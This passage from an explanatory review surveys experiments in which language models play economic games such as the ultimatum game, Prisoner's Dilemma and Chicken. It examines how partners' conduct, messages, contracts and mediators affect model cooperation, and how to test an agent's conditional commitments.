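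The other ten models may have been following a habit or responding to one another. Contributions would also hold steady if copies matched one another exactly, and would rise if each copy gave slightly more than the previous round's average. The game did not vary a partner's conduct, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The results do suggest that any habit is specific to a game rather than general to the model, since Qwen3-4B contributed everything in the first and last rounds here but never cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

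Bin Tareaf did control the other side's conduct by presenting each model with the same series of offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player offers another a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. The offers ranged from 10 to 50 points. In a second version, a player who refused received 40 points, so refusing earned more than accepting an offer below 40 but less than accepting one above 40.

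Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek's R1 and the only one trained to reason, correctly chose which offers to accept. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. People have a similar cutoff in the ordinary game, so Qwen3-32B may have reproduced a result from its training data instead of working out how many points it would get by refusing.

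These models also responded to punishment differently from people. Human groups contribute more when players can pay to reduce one another's points. When the researcher added this option, final contributions fell in four of the nine models with enough data, and they fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishing. The threat in an agent's conditional commitment may therefore fail to make such a partner cooperate. The largest model in this study had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

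### Responding to what others say

An agent often has to act before it can see what its partner does, relying only on the partner's word or a contract. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how such information changes a model's choice. They wrote 1,535 scenarios with the help of GPT-5.1, each with the structure of a simple game. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision.

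Cobben and colleagues first gave the models no information about the other player. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated in 98 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast both cooperated in 2 per cent. These figures measure what each model does by default, since neither had a partner's behaviour to respond to. When the researchers paired Claude's choices with those of the other models, its rate of mutual cooperation fell by 44 percentage points.

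The researchers then added a sentence or two to the prompt for six models. One version said that the other party had sent a message announcing the cooperative act. Another said that the other party had signed a binding contract to carry it out. Over all the games, the contract raised the share in which two copies reached the best joint outcome only from 62 to 65 per cent.

In Chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with the message and 38 per cent with the contract. The models clearly responded to what they read. Each copy had read that the other would swerve, and a driver who is sure of that does best to go straight.

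The crashes are weaker evidence about contracts than they seem, because the contract existed only in the prompt and nothing stopped the party that had supposedly signed it from driving straight. A real contract that forced one driver to swerve would have prevented the crash. But the result illustrates why an unconditional promise to yield is a poor way to get cooperation. Cobben and colleagues didn't test a conditional promise, in which the other driver will swerve only if the model does. They also never told a model that the other party would defect, so we can compare a cooperative announcement only with no announcement.

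A mediator's recommendation had a much larger effect, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. However, the mediator told the models what to do, so they may have followed its advice without responding to the other player.

### Messages in repeated play

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model play one of four games for ten rounds. In half the pairs, each agent wrote the other a sentence before every move. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 64 per cent of the time without messages and 19 per cent of the time with them. More pairs also settled on mutual cooperation when they exchanged messages.

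Without messages, both players in most pairs of Qwen agents switched between cooperating and defecting every round, even in a game where cooperating was always better. They usually switched together, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. Two agents playing tit for tat, each copying the other's last move, can't produce this pattern. If they start with the same move, they repeat it forever, and if they start with different moves, they take turns defecting.

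To test whether message content mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed the same histories and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced the expected switching rate by 13 percentage points compared with no message, and irrelevant text reduced it by 7 points, so part of the reduction may come from having any extra text in the prompt. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message barely reduced switching, although Granite was far steadier in whole games with messages than in those without. Earlier messages, or the agent's own, may have mattered more.

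A second replay comes close to testing for conditional cooperation. The researchers changed the partner's last move and paired each version with a standard message that either stressed mutual benefit or put the sender's interests first. All four models responded to the combination of move and message. For Gemma, changing the message shifted the expected rate of switching moves by 12 points in one direction after the partner had cooperated and by 24 points in the other after it had defected. The effect of a partner's message therefore depended on what the partner had just done. But the researchers measured how likely an agent was to change its move, not how likely it was to cooperate, so the result doesn't show that the models reward cooperation.

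### Measuring the condition

Most models in these experiments respond to what their partners do, but the experiments give only weak support to the idea that models are conditional cooperators. The response varies from model to model and is sometimes the opposite of what a conditional cooperator would do. In CoopEval, too, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

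A model that maximizes its points will defect in a single encounter unless something binds it to cooperate, so a failure to reciprocate isn't always a mistake. The same model may do better by reciprocating in repeated play. Researchers therefore have to test an agent with the same enforcement and expected number of rounds it will face in use.

A simple experiment could test a commitment like A's. A promises to cooperate if B does, and a scripted B then cooperates in half the runs and defects in the other half, with the same prompt and earlier history. Suppose A cooperates in 90 per cent of the runs where B cooperated and 70 per cent of those where B defected. A looks cooperative, but B would earn more by defecting, averaging 2.4 rather than 1.8. If A cooperated in only 10 per cent of the runs where B defected, defecting would earn B an average of 1.2.

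The researchers should also repeat the runs with changes that ought to make no difference. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two possible moves in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, and Grok's rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended heavily on the size of the numbers. If such details affect A's choices more than B's conduct does, B can't rely on A to follow its condition, even if A passes the test with one version of the prompt. A condition written as a short program that binds A would avoid this problem.
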